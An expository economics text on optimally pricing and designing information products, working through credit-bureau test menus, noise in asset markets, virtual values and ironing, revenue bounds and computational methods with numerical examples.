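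Some mistakes are often worse than others. Giving a standard loan to someone who will default probably costs more than giving a small one. The value of correcting a mistake then depends on the mistake, and the general result is weaker: each item rules out at least one wrong recommendation in at least one state. If an item ruled out none, the seller could make the worst recommendation in each state slightly rarer and the best one slightly more common, in amounts that give every buyer who follows the recommendations the same gain. A buyer who used the report differently would gain no more, because no change in a decision helps more than replacing the worst option with the best. The seller could therefore raise the price without losing any buyers or changing which item they choose. Bergemann and Ottaviani describe the result as removing the buyer's uncertainty "along some dimension".

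All of this assumes that the seller can reveal the state perfectly, which a real credit bureau can't do. Bergemann and Bonatti treat the bureau's product as a statistical test. The seller has a riskiness score and reports only whether it is above a threshold. Each threshold gives a different mix of false alarms and missed defaults. With an imperfect score, both kinds of error may be unavoidable, but an optimal test makes one kind as rare as the data allow, given the rate of the other. The seller adjusts the threshold for each buyer instead of adding random noise to the answers.

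This can work very well. Suppose the seller has only the three-grade credit report from the earlier example. It could offer a strict version, in which only the top grade counts as good, and a lenient version, in which only the bottom grade counts as bad.

| Product | Worth to the high type (p = 0.7) | Worth to the low type (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| All three grades | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Strict version | 0 | 0.04 |
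| Lenient version | 0.11 | 0 |

The strict version is worth as much as the full report to the low type and nothing to the high type, so the seller can charge 0.04 for it and 0.11 for the full report. With equal numbers of each type, the seller earns an average of 0.075 per lender, compared with at most 0.055 from selling only the full report. Neither type loses information it would have used, so here the seller separates them without waste.

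### When the buyers trade with each other

According to QuantEcon, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin conclude that a seller should not add unbiased noise to its data unless it has to anonymise them or its buyers compete with each other. (Symmetric noise can also be optimal when buyers share a belief and differ privately in the decision they face, as *Screening Frontiers* (2026) finds.)

Competition between buyers is the main exception. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) considers a seller who knows something about the value of an asset and sells signals to many traders. The traders start with the same beliefs, so there is no high type who might switch to a cheaper product. The seller may still prefer to sell noisy signals, with a different error for each trader.

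The reason is that information leaks through the market price. A trader who learns that the asset is worth more than its price buys some, which pushes the price up. Other traders see the rise and infer that somebody has good news, so they learn part of what the seller is selling without paying for it. The more precise the signals, the more heavily their owners trade on them, and the more the price reveals. If everyone had nearly perfect information, the price would nearly equal the asset's value and nobody would pay for a signal. The price stays an imperfect guide only because some people trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash.

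García and Urošević (2011), in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets*, restate the model in a form that makes the trade-off easy to calculate. All random quantities follow normal distributions, and precision means one divided by the variance. Before any trading, everyone knows the asset's value with precision 1. Each signal equals the true value plus an error of precision s, independent of the other traders' errors. Let τ be the traders' aversion to risk, and let σ be the standard deviation of the random trades per trader. If everyone buys a signal, anyone who looks at the price knows the asset's value with precision 1 + s²/(τσ)², and a trader's own signal adds s to that. The signal is then worth

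(1/2τ) log[ 1 + s / (1 + s²/(τσ)²) ]

Inside the brackets, s is what the signal adds and the denominator is what everyone already knows, including what they learn from the price for free. When s is small, a better signal is worth more. When s is large, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so a better signal is worth less. The seller earns most at s = τσ, which means adding an error with variance 1/(τσ). With τ and σ both equal to 1, the numbers are:

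| Precision of each signal | Precision from the price alone | Precision with the price and a signal | What each trader would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 101 | 111 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 10,001 | 10,101 | 0.005 |

The seller could limit leakage by selling to fewer traders, but in this model adding noise works better. If the seller sold signals of precision 2 to half the traders, the price would reveal exactly as much as when every trader has a signal of precision 1. Each buyer would pay 0.347, an average of only 0.173 across all traders in the market.

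It also matters that the errors differ from trader to trader. Suppose the seller sent everyone the same noisy figure with precision 1. All the traders would act on it, so the price would reflect the figure, including its error. The price alone would give a precision of 1.5, and buying the figure would raise it only to 2 because the price already carries part of the same information, so each trader would pay 0.144. Separate errors cancel out in the price, and each trader still has a signal that nobody else has. As Bergemann and Bonatti note, the seller can do this without treating traders differently. It can sell them all signals of the same quality and draw each error separately.

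The argument against noise in the lender example fails in an asset market. It relied on a more accurate report being worth more to its buyer and making no difference to anyone else. Making all traders' signals more accurate also makes the price more informative, and beyond a certain point this lowers what every trader would pay for a signal.

How much noise to sell, and to how many traders, depends on the market. Suppose the random trades come from many independent people and mostly cancel out as the market grows. The price would then reveal everything if any fixed share of traders held signals of a fixed quality. García and Urošević show that the seller does best in this case by selling the poorest signals it can to a shrinking share of the market. There is evidence that investment newsletters contain little information, and García and Urošević think their result fits it better than the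 original model does. In *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (García and Sangiorgi, 2011), traders take account of their own effect on the price, and the seller either sells very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or sells the most precise information it can to a few.

Similar effects arise when the buyers are firms selling competing products. Bergemann and Bonatti report a result by Bergemann and Morris that an industry's total profit can be highest when each firm gets a signal about market conditions with a separate error, provided each firm has a strong enough incentive to produce less if its rivals produce more. Separate errors keep the firms from all expanding at once. *Information Sale and Competition* describes the seller's general trade-off. More precise information helps each customer make better decisions but also changes how customers affect one another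 in the markets where they compete.

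## When does a seller need more than one product, and how much does the menu earn?

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin proved that with two states and two decisions, a seller can maximize revenue by offering full information and at most one partial test. A credit bureau therefore doesn't need a separate report for each belief its clients hold about a borrower, even when they hold many beliefs rather than just 0.2 and 0.7. Often full information alone is enough. Whether adding the partial test raises revenue depends on how many lenders hold each belief.

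### One number for each test

Every test on an optimal menu is one-sided, so a single number describes it. With a and b again standing for its accuracy on good and bad borrowers, let

q = a − b

When q is negative, the test never clears a bad borrower and clears a share 1 + q of the good ones. When q is positive, it clears every good borrower and catches a share 1 − q of the bad ones. The x = 0.8 test has q = −0.2, and full information has q = 0. A test gives the lender no information at q = −1, where every report is bad, or at q = 1, where every report is good. The shortcut works only for one-sided tests. In QuantEcon's example, tests with 80, 90 and 100 percent accuracy in both states all have q = 0, yet a lender at p = 0.5 would pay 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for them.

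A lender who follows a one-sided test is right with probability

1 + pq − max(q, 0)

As p rises, this changes at the rate q, so more optimistic lenders lean towards tests with a higher q. Compare full information with the x = 0.8 test. Going from a lender at 0.3 to a lender at 0.6 adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the advantage of full information. If the lender at 0.3 prefers full information at the posted prices, the lender at 0.6 must prefer it too. In general, adding the incentive constraints of two lenders with beliefs p₁ < p₂ gives

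(p₂ − p₁)(q₂ − q₁) ≥ 0

So on any menu, q never falls as p rises. This includes lenders who buy nothing, who have q = −1 if they refuse everyone and q = 1 if they lend to everyone.

The seller faces another restriction, which has no counterpart in the sale of ordinary goods. Let U(p) be the payoff that a lender with belief p expects after paying for its test. A lender who is certain of default refuses the loan, is always right and pays nothing, so U(0) = 1. A lender who is certain of repayment always lends, so U(1) = 1 as well. Between these ends, U changes at the rate q(p). A slightly more optimistic lender might also switch products, but this makes almost no difference to its payoff, because a lender on the point of switching is indifferent between the two. Since U starts at 1 and finishes at 1, its rises and falls must cancel out:

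∫₀¹ q(p) dp = 0

The integral gives every belief the same weight, however many lenders hold it.

If the bureau tried to charge 0.15 for full information to lenders who would otherwise refuse, and 0.25 to lenders who would otherwise lend, q would be −1 up to p = 0.15, 0 from there to 0.75, and 1 above that. The integral would then be 0.10 instead of zero. Such a menu is impossible because the optimistic lenders would pay the lower price. With an ordinary good, surplus is fixed at only one end of the range of buyers. A buyer who values the good at nothing gets no surplus, but no similar rule fixes the surplus of the buyer who values it most.

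### Why one price is enough for an ordinary good

Riley and Zeckhauser showed that a seller of one item should post one price. To see why, suppose the seller offers a half chance of getting the item for 2, and the item itself for 5. Buyers who value the item at 4 or more will take at least the half chance, and those who value it at 6 or more will pay the extra 3 for certainty. The seller therefore earns exactly the average of what it would earn by posting a price of 4 and by posting a price of 6. The better of those two prices earns at least as much as the average, so the seller can drop the lottery. The same argument applies to any longer menu.

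A partial test also splits full information into two pieces. Suppose the test clears a share x of good borrowers and no bad ones, and the bureau charges xr for it and a further (1 − x)s for full information. A lender who would otherwise refuse buys the test if its belief is at least r, and upgrades if its belief is at least s. It is as if the bureau were charging these lenders a price of r for a share x of full information and a price of s for the rest. Lenders who would otherwise lend have little use for the partial test. They see only the total price of full information,

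T = xr + (1 − x)s

The integral condition requires the optimists' price to equal the average of the two prices that the pessimists face. A seller of an ordinary good could replace those two prices with the better one. The bureau can't do that without also changing T, which may already suit the optimists.

*Selling Training Data* turns this way of looking at a menu into a proof that two products are enough. Each side of the market faces a set of cutoffs with weights. The weights on each side must add up to one, and the average prices on the two sides must agree, which makes three equations. Revenue is linear in the weights, so some best menu has at most three cutoffs. Each side needs at least one, so one side has a single price and the other has at most two. If F(p) is the share of lenders with beliefs up to p, revenue per lender is

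xr[F(s) − F(r)] + T[F(1 − T) − F(s)]

The bureau chooses r, s and x to maximise this. If the partial test has to suit the optimists, the bureau first swaps the names of the two states. The menu for lenders at 0.2 and 0.7 is the case r = 0.2, s = 0.7 and x = 0.8, which gives prices of 0.16 and 0.30.

### Virtual values and ironing

A buyer type's virtual value is the extra revenue from giving buyers of that type slightly more of the product, minus the discounts that keep higher-value buyers from switching to that type's version. If there are few higher-value buyers, the discounts cost little and the virtual value is high.

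An ordinary monopolist would like to sell to every buyer with a positive virtual value, which works as long as virtual values rise with willingness to pay. If they fall over some range, the monopolist would like to give more to a low-value buyer than to a high-value one, but the high-value buyer would then choose the low-value buyer's product. The monopolist therefore has to treat a range of buyers alike. Ironing, a procedure from Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions, replaces the virtual values over that range with an average, so the resulting curve never falls.

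To write this down for lenders, let f(p) be the density of lenders at belief p. Each lender's payment is its payoff from following the test minus U(p). Averaging the payments over all lenders and using the integral condition gives revenue as

∫₀¹ {[p f(p) + F(p)] q(p) − f(p) max(q(p), 0)} dp

There are two virtual values, because raising q improves a strict test but worsens a lenient one:

S(p) = p f(p) + F(p), for raising q from −1 towards 0

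L(p) = (p − 1) f(p) + F(p), for raising q from 0 towards 1

The bureau compares S and L with a threshold λ, which it sets so that the integral of q is zero. If S and L both rise with p, lenders with S below λ get no information, those with S above λ and L below λ get full information, and those with L above λ get none.

If S falls somewhere, ironing flattens part of it, and the flat part may lie exactly at λ. The bureau then earns the same from the lenders on the flat part however much information they get, from none to full. With an ordinary good, the seller could pick either extreme. Here, full information for the whole group would make the integral positive, and no information would make it negative. The second product is a partial test for all of them, which brings the integral to zero. QuantEcon ironed the curves by hand for the clustered population described below and got the same menu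 as by computer.

### Evenly spread beliefs

Suppose every belief from 0 to 1 is equally common. Then f(p) = 1 and F(p) = p, so S(p) = 2p and L(p) = 2p − 1. Both increase with p, and with λ = 1/2 the cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.75. The bureau sells only full information, at a price of 0.25, and lenders with beliefs from 0.25 to 0.75 buy it.

At price T, lenders between T and 1 − T buy, so revenue per lender is T(1 − 2T), which is highest at T = 0.25. At that price, half the lenders buy and the bureau earns 0.125 per lender. Full information for everyone would be worth 0.25 per lender. The bureau collects half of that, its customers keep a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost because the most confident lenders don't buy.

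Unequal stakes change the price but not the number of products. If a correct loan earned 3 and a correct refusal earned 1, the bureau would charge 0.375, and lenders with beliefs from 0.125 to 0.625 would buy.

### Clustered beliefs

QuantEcon's other main example, which follows Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, has two equally large groups of lenders. One has beliefs clustered around 0.2, and the other around 0.67. The best menu now has two products:

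| Product | Good borrowers it clears | Price | Beliefs of its buyers | Share of lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test | 79% | 0.14 | 0.175 to 0.55 | 35% |
| Full information | 100% | 0.26 | 0.55 to 0.745 | 47% |
| None | – | – | Below 0.175 or above 0.745 | 18% |

The bureau earns 0.1675 per lender from the menu. If it sold only full information, its best price would be 0.223, about 69 percent of lenders would buy, and it would earn 0.1547 per lender. The second product therefore raises revenue by 8.3 percent.

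The single price is a compromise, too high for much of the lower cluster and lower than most of the upper cluster would pay. With two products, the lower cluster can buy most of the information at a rate equivalent to 0.175 for all of it, while the upper cluster pays 0.26 for all of it. The last fifth of the information is sold at a rate of 0.55, which is more than any lender would pay for full information. The seller sets that rate to bring the average up to the price that suits the upper cluster, and intends hardly any lender in the lower cluster to upgrade.

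The lender at 0.5 would pay more for full information than any other lender, but it buys the partial test. That test is worth 0.393 to it and leaves it about 0.256 after paying, compared with 0.244 if it bought full information. To get this lender to buy full information at the current price, the bureau would have to cut the partial test's accuracy on good borrowers from 79 to about 75 percent and lower the test's price. This would lose money because many lenders have beliefs near 0.2 and few have beliefs near 0.5.

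The bureau also does worse here than it did with two types. When half the lenders were at exactly 0.2 and half at exactly 0.7, it collected 0.23 out of a possible 0.25. Here full information for everyone would be worth about 0.27, and the bureau collects 62 percent of that. Even in narrow clusters, some lenders value information slightly more than the price and keep the difference, while others value it slightly less and don't buy.

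### What kind of population needs a second product

According to QuantEcon, whether ironing is necessary depends on how steeply the number of lenders changes from one belief to the next. This corrects Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's remark that ironing becomes necessary when most buyers are already well informed, with beliefs near 0 or 1.

Differentiating the two virtual values shows that S rises wherever p²f(p) rises, and L rises wherever (1 − p)²f(p) falls. The bureau therefore needs ironing only if the density somewhere falls faster than 1/p² or climbs faster than 1/(1 − p)². Between beliefs of 0.2 and 0.3, for example, a drop of more than 56 percent in the density is too steep. QuantEcon tried several populations:

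| Population | Lenders within 0.15 of certainty | Products | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped, thinning out gradually from both ends | 64% | 1 | 0.23 |
| Steep clusters around 0.03 and 0.91 | 95% | 2 | 0.025 and 0.067 |
| One steep cluster around 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.38 |
| One steep cluster around 0.67 | 0% | 2 | 0.03 and 0.27 |

Most lenders in the first two populations are well informed, but the seller needs a partial test only for the steeply clustered one. The last two populations show that steepness is necessary but not sufficient. The cluster around 0.5 is symmetric, so the same price suits pessimists and optimists. The integral condition then holds automatically, each half of the market is like the market for an ordinary good, and one price is best.

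For the cluster around 0.67, the exact optimum includes a partial test for lenders with beliefs between 0.164 and 0.289. Almost no lenders in this population hold such beliefs, so the second product adds almost nothing to revenue, and the case is less of an exception than it looks. A partial test adds significant revenue when there are large groups on both sides of 0.5 and the best price differs between them, as in the earlier two-cluster example.

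### How much a single product can lose

A seller might reasonably give up 8 percent of revenue to keep its price list simple. Bergemann and colleagues studied how much it could lose in the worst case. In any menu of k products, at least one brings in 1/k or more of the revenue. If the seller instead offers only full information at that product's price, the product's buyers will still buy, because full information is worth at least as much to them. Full information alone therefore earns at least 1/k of the menu's revenue. With two states and two decisions, the best menu needs at most two products, so it can earn at most twice as much as selling full information at a single price.

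The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose nine in ten lenders put the chance of repayment at 0.01 and the rest put it at 0.9. Full information is worth 0.01 to the first group and 0.10 to the second, so a bureau that sells only full information earns 0.01 per lender at either price. With two products, the bureau can charge 0.10 for full information and 0.009 for a test that clears 90 percent of good borrowers. It then earns 0.018 per lender, or 81 percent more. The gain approaches 100 percent as both groups become surer of their decisions and the group that would pay more becomes rarer.

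With many states, different buyers may need entirely different facts, and a single price does worse. Suppose one buyer would pay 100 for one fact, ten would pay 10 each for another, and a hundred would pay 1 each for a third. Selling the facts separately earns 300. Selling all three together earns 111 at a price of 1, and less at 10 or 100. Li, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally*, proved that with n types, selling full information always earns at least 1/n of the best menu's revenue, and that no better guarantee is possible. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* gives an example close to this limit. As in the example above, the more buyers a type has, the less each will pay, and every type is worth the same total to the seller.

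### More decisions

With only two states, the guarantee can depend on the number of decisions instead of the number of types. Suppose the lender can also make loans of intermediate sizes, each the best choice over some range of beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues proved that with m possible decisions, selling only full information earns at least 1/(3m − 1) of the maximum possible revenue.

Their proof solves an easier version of the seller's problem. It ignores the possibility that a buyer who takes a product meant for someone else might use its signals in an unintended way, for example by making a small loan when the report recommends a large one. Removing constraints cannot lower the seller's revenue, so the easier problem gives an upper limit on revenue. It also has a solution made up of one-sided tests that recommend only the two extreme decisions, so the single number q again describes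 each product. As before, q must never fall and its integral is fixed. Each intermediate decision adds one participation constraint, since a lender who would make a medium-sized loan without information must do at least as well by buying. As in the two-decision case, the number of products depends on the number of constraints, and at most 3m − 1 products are necessary. The argument about the best-selling product then gives the guarantee.

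The loss can grow in proportion to m. This happens in an example where the share of lenders willing to pay at least T for full information is proportional to 1/T. Doubling the price then halves the number of buyers, so every price in the range earns the same revenue. The total value of the information is much larger than this revenue because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest values. The decisions' payoffs make this ratio roughly double with each extra decision, so each one adds a constant amount to the total. A separate partial test for each intermediate decision lets the seller collect a fixed fraction of that total.

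A menu with k products can earn at most k times as much as selling full information alone, so the best menu sometimes needs a number of products that grows at least in proportion to the number of decisions. For any fixed menu size, there are markets where a menu that small earns only a tiny fraction of the best possible revenue. Bergemann and colleagues left open whether the number of decisions puts an upper limit on the size of the best menu.

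These are worst cases and quite unlikely to arise in practice. The constants in the proof establish a loss only when there are at least 28 decisions. Even with ten decisions, the payments in the construction would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the payoff from a correct decision. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but gives little indication of how much an actual bureau would lose.

Bergemann and colleagues also give a condition under which selling only full information is best, however many decisions there are. Both virtual values must never fall, and the lenders just willing to buy, at either end of the belief scale, must be ones who would otherwise take an extreme decision. Suppose beliefs are evenly spread and a small loan earns 0.7 whether or not the borrower repays. Without information, lenders between 0.3 and 0.7 would make the small loan. Full information is worth 0.3 to them, so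 they buy it at 0.25. The lenders just willing to buy are at 0.25 and 0.75 and would otherwise refuse or lend in full, so the bureau needs only one product, at the same price as before. If the small loan earned more than 0.75, the condition would fail, because these lenders would prefer the small loan to either extreme.

### Three states

When the borrower may repay on time, repay late or default, a lender's belief consists of two numbers, so lenders occupy points in a triangle instead of on a line. Bergemann and colleagues showed that, if a lender earns 1 only for the right decision, there is no longer a fixed limit on how much revenue a seller can lose by offering a single product. With N types, the best menu can earn more than full information alone by a factor that grows at least as fast as N^(1/7).

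Their proof adapts a construction that Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan devised for selling several goods at once. It starts from points on thin nested arcs in the triangle, all in roughly the same direction from one corner. Each type gets its own test, which it values more than any earlier type's test by some margin. The sum of these margins is a lower bound on the ratio of what the menu can earn to what full information earns. The margins shrink as types are added, with the k-th proportional to k^(−6/7), so the sum of N margins grows like N^(1/7). This growth is slow, since multiplying N^(1/7) by ten takes ten million times as many types. The construction needs the triangle because a line doesn't have enough room to keep so many types apart.

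When lenders' beliefs are spread evenly over the triangle, the seller again does best with a single product, full information at a price of 1/3. Two thirds of lenders buy, so revenue is 2/9 per lender. A line of calculus shows that 1/3 is the best price for full information. Proving that no menu of partial tests does better is much harder, because there are infinitely many to rule out. Bergemann and colleagues do it with a dual problem, which minimizes the cost of moving a certain distribution of weight around the triangle. The cost of any valid plan is an upper limit on the revenue from any menu. They found a plan that costs exactly 2/9, so the single price is optimal.

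### Computing the best menu

Outside these special cases there is no general formula, but a computer can often find the best menu. Cai and Velegkas (2020), in *How to Sell Information Optimally*, wrote the seller's problem as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The unknowns are each type's signal probabilities and price, which must satisfy the usual participation and incentive constraints.

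The incentive constraints are the difficult part because a buyer who takes another type's product can respond to its signals in any way. With ten signals and ten decisions, there are ten billion possible ways to respond, and a direct approach would need a constraint for each. Cai and Velegkas instead add one variable for each signal and require it to be at least as large as the buyer's payoff from every possible decision after that signal, which replaces the ten billion constraints with a hundred inequalities. Computing time grows only polynomially in the numbers of types, states and decisions.

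The method extends to several competing buyers, only one of whom can receive the information. Ten buyers with ten possible types each can produce ten billion combinations of types, but the algorithm's running time depends on the number of individual types, which is one hundred.

Some buyers have too many possible decisions to list. A driver crossing a city has a huge number of routes, but a navigation program can quickly find the best one for any given traffic forecast. Cai and Velegkas showed that, with such a program and a fixed number of states, a seller can find a menu that earns within any chosen margin of the best revenue, in a time that doesn't depend on the number of decisions. Their method merges signals that have nearly the same implications and rounds off the probabilities. This may leave some buyers slightly preferring a cheaper product, so the method also cuts every price by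 the same small percentage. The most expensive products then get the largest discounts in money terms, which leaves buyers little reason to trade down.

When the buyer's best decision is hard to compute, so is the best price. Cai and Velegkas give an example with two states and a single type of buyer, whose decision involves solving a logic puzzle. Because there is only one type, the seller should sell full information at the buyer's full valuation. But that valuation depends on how well the buyer could do without the information, which the seller can't work out without solving the puzzle. In such cases, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than half of the best revenue unless P = NP, which would mean that every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve.

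The number of states can also make the best menu hard to compute, because twenty yes-or-no facts already make more than a million states. Li and colleagues avoid listing every state or writing out the full menu. Once the buyer has reported its type, their algorithm mixes the true state with a random sample of other states, solves the linear program for that sample alone, and sends the signal that the solution prescribes for the true state. The buyer has no reason to misreport its type, because before the sale the true state is one more random draw from the same distribution. The sample size depends on the numbers of types and decisions and on the accuracy the seller wants, but not on the number of states. In a test with real traffic data and buyers choosing routes, 40 sampled states were enough to earn 95 percent of the best revenue.

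## Does the answer change with what the buyer privately knows?

So far, every lender has read its own file before choosing from the menu, and the seller didn't know whether that file was clean or troubled. Suppose the seller instead offers a subscription before any applicant arrives. As before, half of all applicants repay, and the file looks clean for 84 percent of good borrowers and 36 percent of bad ones. A lender that goes by its file is right 74 percent of the time, so full information is worth 0.26 to it. Because no lender has read its file yet, all lenders with such files value full information equally, and the seller can charge each of them 0.26, compared with the 0.244 it earned from the menu when lenders had already read their files.

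The seller's difficulty returns if some lenders have no files. A lender without a file puts the chance of repayment at 0.5 and would pay 0.50 for full information. *Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2026) studies this kind of market, in which a buyer's type is the data source it owns and the buyer shops before seeing what that source will show.

### A flag for misleading files

Lenders without files would buy full information at the file owners' price. If the seller's report is unrelated to the errors in the file, degrading it doesn't help the seller. With equal numbers of each type, the seller earns the most by selling everyone full information at 0.26.

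The seller can do much better with a flag that marks the applicants whose files point to the wrong decision. These are the 8 percent of applicants who are good borrowers with troubled files and the 18 percent who are bad borrowers with clean files. A file owner that reverses its decision on every flagged applicant is always right, so the flag is worth as much to it as full information. A lender without a file has no such decision to reverse, but it can refuse everyone with a flag and lend to the rest, which makes it right 60 percent of the time instead of 50.

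| Product | Worth to a lender with a file | Worth to a lender without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| The flag | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The seller charges 0.26 for the flag and 0.50 for full information. It earns 0.38 per lender, 46 percent more than before, and every lender always makes the right decision.

In Skënderaj's example, a monopolist sells concert tickets to students, who would pay $50, and professionals, who would pay $100. Professionals are 70 percent of the market. Without data, the monopolist charges everyone $100 and earns $70 per potential customer. Full data would let it tell the two groups apart and earn $85, so the data is worth $15. A monopolist that already knows whether each customer lives in a house or an apartment can charge house residents, who are mostly professionals, $100 and apartment residents, who are mostly students, $50. It already earns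 $73.40 this way, so full data is worth only $11.60 to it.

Suppose the only married people in this market are students in houses and professionals in apartments. These are exactly the customers a monopolist would misprice using residential data alone, so a monopolist with that data would pay $11.60 to know who is married. Civil status is worthless to a monopolist without the residential data, because professionals are the majority of both married and unmarried customers and it would charge everyone $100 regardless. A data broker can therefore offer full data at $15 and civil-status data at $11.60. Monopolists without the residential data will buy the full data, and those with it will buy the civil-status data. If half the monopolists own the residential data, the broker averages $13.30 a customer, compared with at most $11.60 from selling full data at a single price.

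With two possible decisions, this works for any mixture of data sources. Skënderaj proves that a flag is never worth more to another buyer than to the owner of the data it corrects. The owner gains from every reversal, while another buyer who reverses on the same cases will sometimes abandon a correct decision. Doing the opposite of what the flag recommends is no better for the other buyer, because it amounts to switching to a worse default decision and then following the flag from there.

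Although the flag is only a partial signal, its buyer ends up fully informed, so weakening the product affects only those who weren't going to buy it. The seller must know what a lender's file would show about each applicant, but not which lenders have the file. This is plausible when a client sends its records to a broker to be extended, a common service and Skënderaj's motivating case. The lender must also subscribe before it opens the file, because a lender that had already seen a troubled file would value the truth at only 0.20 and would refuse to pay 0.26.

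### More than two decisions

If the buyer has several alternatives, a flag that marks an error no longer tells them which one to choose, so the seller has to reveal the state whenever the buyer is about to make a mistake. In Skënderaj's medical example, a physician faces bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia or lung cancer, all equally likely, and earns 10 for the right treatment and nothing for a wrong one. A physician whose own test can identify bacterial pneumonia would treat the other two conditions as viral pneumonia, and would pay 3.33 to be warned of cancer. A physician with no test would prescribe antibiotics to everyone, and would pay 6.67 for full information. The cancer warning alone is worth only 3.33 to this physician too, so the laboratory can charge each physician the full value of the information they need.

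Full extraction works here because every mistake is equally bad, but it can fail when some mistakes are worse than others. In a numerical version of Skënderaj's counterexample, borrowers are weak, middling or strong with equal probability. A small loan earns 2 from any borrower. A medium loan earns 3 from a middling or strong borrower and nothing from a weak one. A large loan earns 6, but only from a strong borrower. A lender with no data expects to earn 2 whichever size of loan it makes.

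Another lender already has data that identifies strong borrowers. It only needs to tell weak borrowers from middling ones, which is worth 0.33 to it. The seller's report must therefore separate those two groups, but it can give strong borrowers either label, since this lender will ignore their labels. Splitting strong borrowers equally between the two labels makes the report least useful to the lender with no data, which is what the seller wants. If the seller labelled more of them "weak", the lender with no data would start making large loans to people with that label.

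Even with the equal split, the report is worth 0.50 to the lender with no data. That lender makes medium loans to everyone labelled "middling" and gains 1 on each middling borrower and on half of the strong ones. A medium loan to a strong borrower is still a mistake, but a smaller one than a small loan. If the seller charges 0.33, the lender with no data gains 0.17 by buying the report, so the seller must cut the price of full information from 1.67 to 1.50 or make the other lender's report worse. Skënderaj shows that, with two types, the seller can take the whole surplus only if some report completes the low type's information and is worth no more to the high type than to the low type.

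### Buyers who differ in their stakes

Buyers may also agree about the state and differ privately in the decision they face. Li and colleagues and *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* note that a menu problem with different beliefs is usually equivalent to one with a shared belief and different payoffs. A lender at 0.7 who earns 1 for any correct decision makes the same choices as a lender at 0.5 who earns 1.4 for a correct loan and 0.6 for a correct refusal, and who therefore cares more about missing good loans. The lender at 0.2 corresponds to one at 0.5 who earns 0.4 and 1.6, and who cares more about making bad loans.

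*Screening Frontiers* examines buyers who have no such disagreement. All states are equally likely, each buyer treats them alike, and if one buyer would pay more than another for one experiment, it would pay more for any experiment. Buyers still differ in how their payoff rises with their confidence. With two states, let k measure confidence, from 0 at even odds to 1 at certainty. A buyer who must bet a fixed sum on one state gains k. A buyer who can scale the bet to its confidence might gain k², so halving its confidence cuts its gain to a quarter.

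In the paper's main example, each buyer may face either a low-stakes or a high-stakes problem and privately knows t, the probability of the high-stakes one. The example has two versions:

| | Low-stakes payoff | High-stakes payoff | Value kept at k = 0.5 by a buyer with t = 0 | Value kept at k = 0.5 by a buyer with t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | k² | 2k | 25% | 50% |
| Version B | k | k + k² | 50% | 37.5% |

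Full information is worth 1 + t in both versions. In version A, noise removes a larger share of a report's value for the buyers who would pay least, so McAfee's rule for damaged goods implies that adding noise can't raise profit. *Screening Frontiers* proves that the seller should offer only full information. In version B, noise removes a larger share of the value for the buyers who would pay most, and the seller should offer a menu of "truth-or-noise" signals, each of which reports the true state with some probability α and otherwise reports a state drawn at random.

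If t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single price for full information is 1, and everybody buys at that price. In version B, the best menu offers full information at a price of 1.125, which the three quarters of buyers with the highest t choose. The others get noisy signals, with α between 0.5 and 1. Adding these signals to the menu raises revenue by 2.4 percent, from 1 to 1.024.

Random noise was a poor way to separate the lenders at 0.2 and 0.7, but in version B it is the best way. Three signals that are each worth 0.50 to the buyer with t = 0 show why:

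| Signal | Worth to the buyer with t = 1 |
|---|---|
| Truth half the time, noise otherwise | 0.75 |
| Clears half of good borrowers and no bad ones | 0.83 |
| Full report half the time, otherwise a blank page | 1.00 |

A buyer with high stakes gets an extra k² from its confidence, so it benefits most from being certain. The second and third signals sometimes leave the buyer certain. A truth-or-noise signal never does, and it leaves the buyer equally confident after every report, so it is the least attractive to the high type. The seller would gain nothing by making one kind of error more likely than the other, since these buyers agree about which errors matter.

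Economists have often assumed truth-or-noise signals because they are easy to work with, and this result gives a case where the seller can do no better with other signals. The same set of signals is optimal however t is distributed, though the prices change. The proof needs the symmetry, which fails for a lender that loses more on a bad loan than it gains on a good one.

### Loans of any size

*Selling Information* (Zhong, 2016) gives the buyer a wide range of possible actions and lets buyer and seller each hold a private signal. The seller's signal has two possible values and contains all the relevant information in the buyer's. The buyer's signal therefore matters only because it shapes the buyer's belief about what the seller knows, and this belief is again the buyer's type.

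Zhong's worked example fits a lender choosing how much to lend. The right amount is 1 if the borrower will repay and 0 if not, and the lender loses the square of its error. A lender who believes the borrower will repay with probability p lends p and expects to lose p(1 − p), so full information is worth p(1 − p) to it. Beliefs are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The seller's best menu for this population has infinitely many products, whereas it had only one when buyers chose between two decisions.

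Lenders with beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75 buy full information. More confident lenders buy one-sided tests that are conclusive about the state they think less likely. For the optimists, Zhong's formula gives these tests:

| Lender's belief p | Bad borrowers its test catches |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% |
| 0.76 | 90% |
| 0.78 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 38% |
| Above 0.82 | No test |

Pessimists get the mirror image, and those below 0.18 buy nothing.

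The reason is again that a damaged test loses a larger share of its value for high-value buyers. With only two decisions, all lenders who would otherwise lend lost the same share. When the lender can vary the loan, a test that catches 38 percent of bad borrowers gives a lender at 0.8 33 percent of the value of full information, but gives a lender at 0.6 only 27 percent. If the test finds nothing wrong, the first lender's belief rises to 0.87 and it lends close to the full amount. The second lender's belief rises to 0.71 and it makes a medium-sized loan, which is a poor choice whether the borrower repays or defaults. Zhong describes the same effect in terms of how risky the buyer's action is after an inconclusive report.

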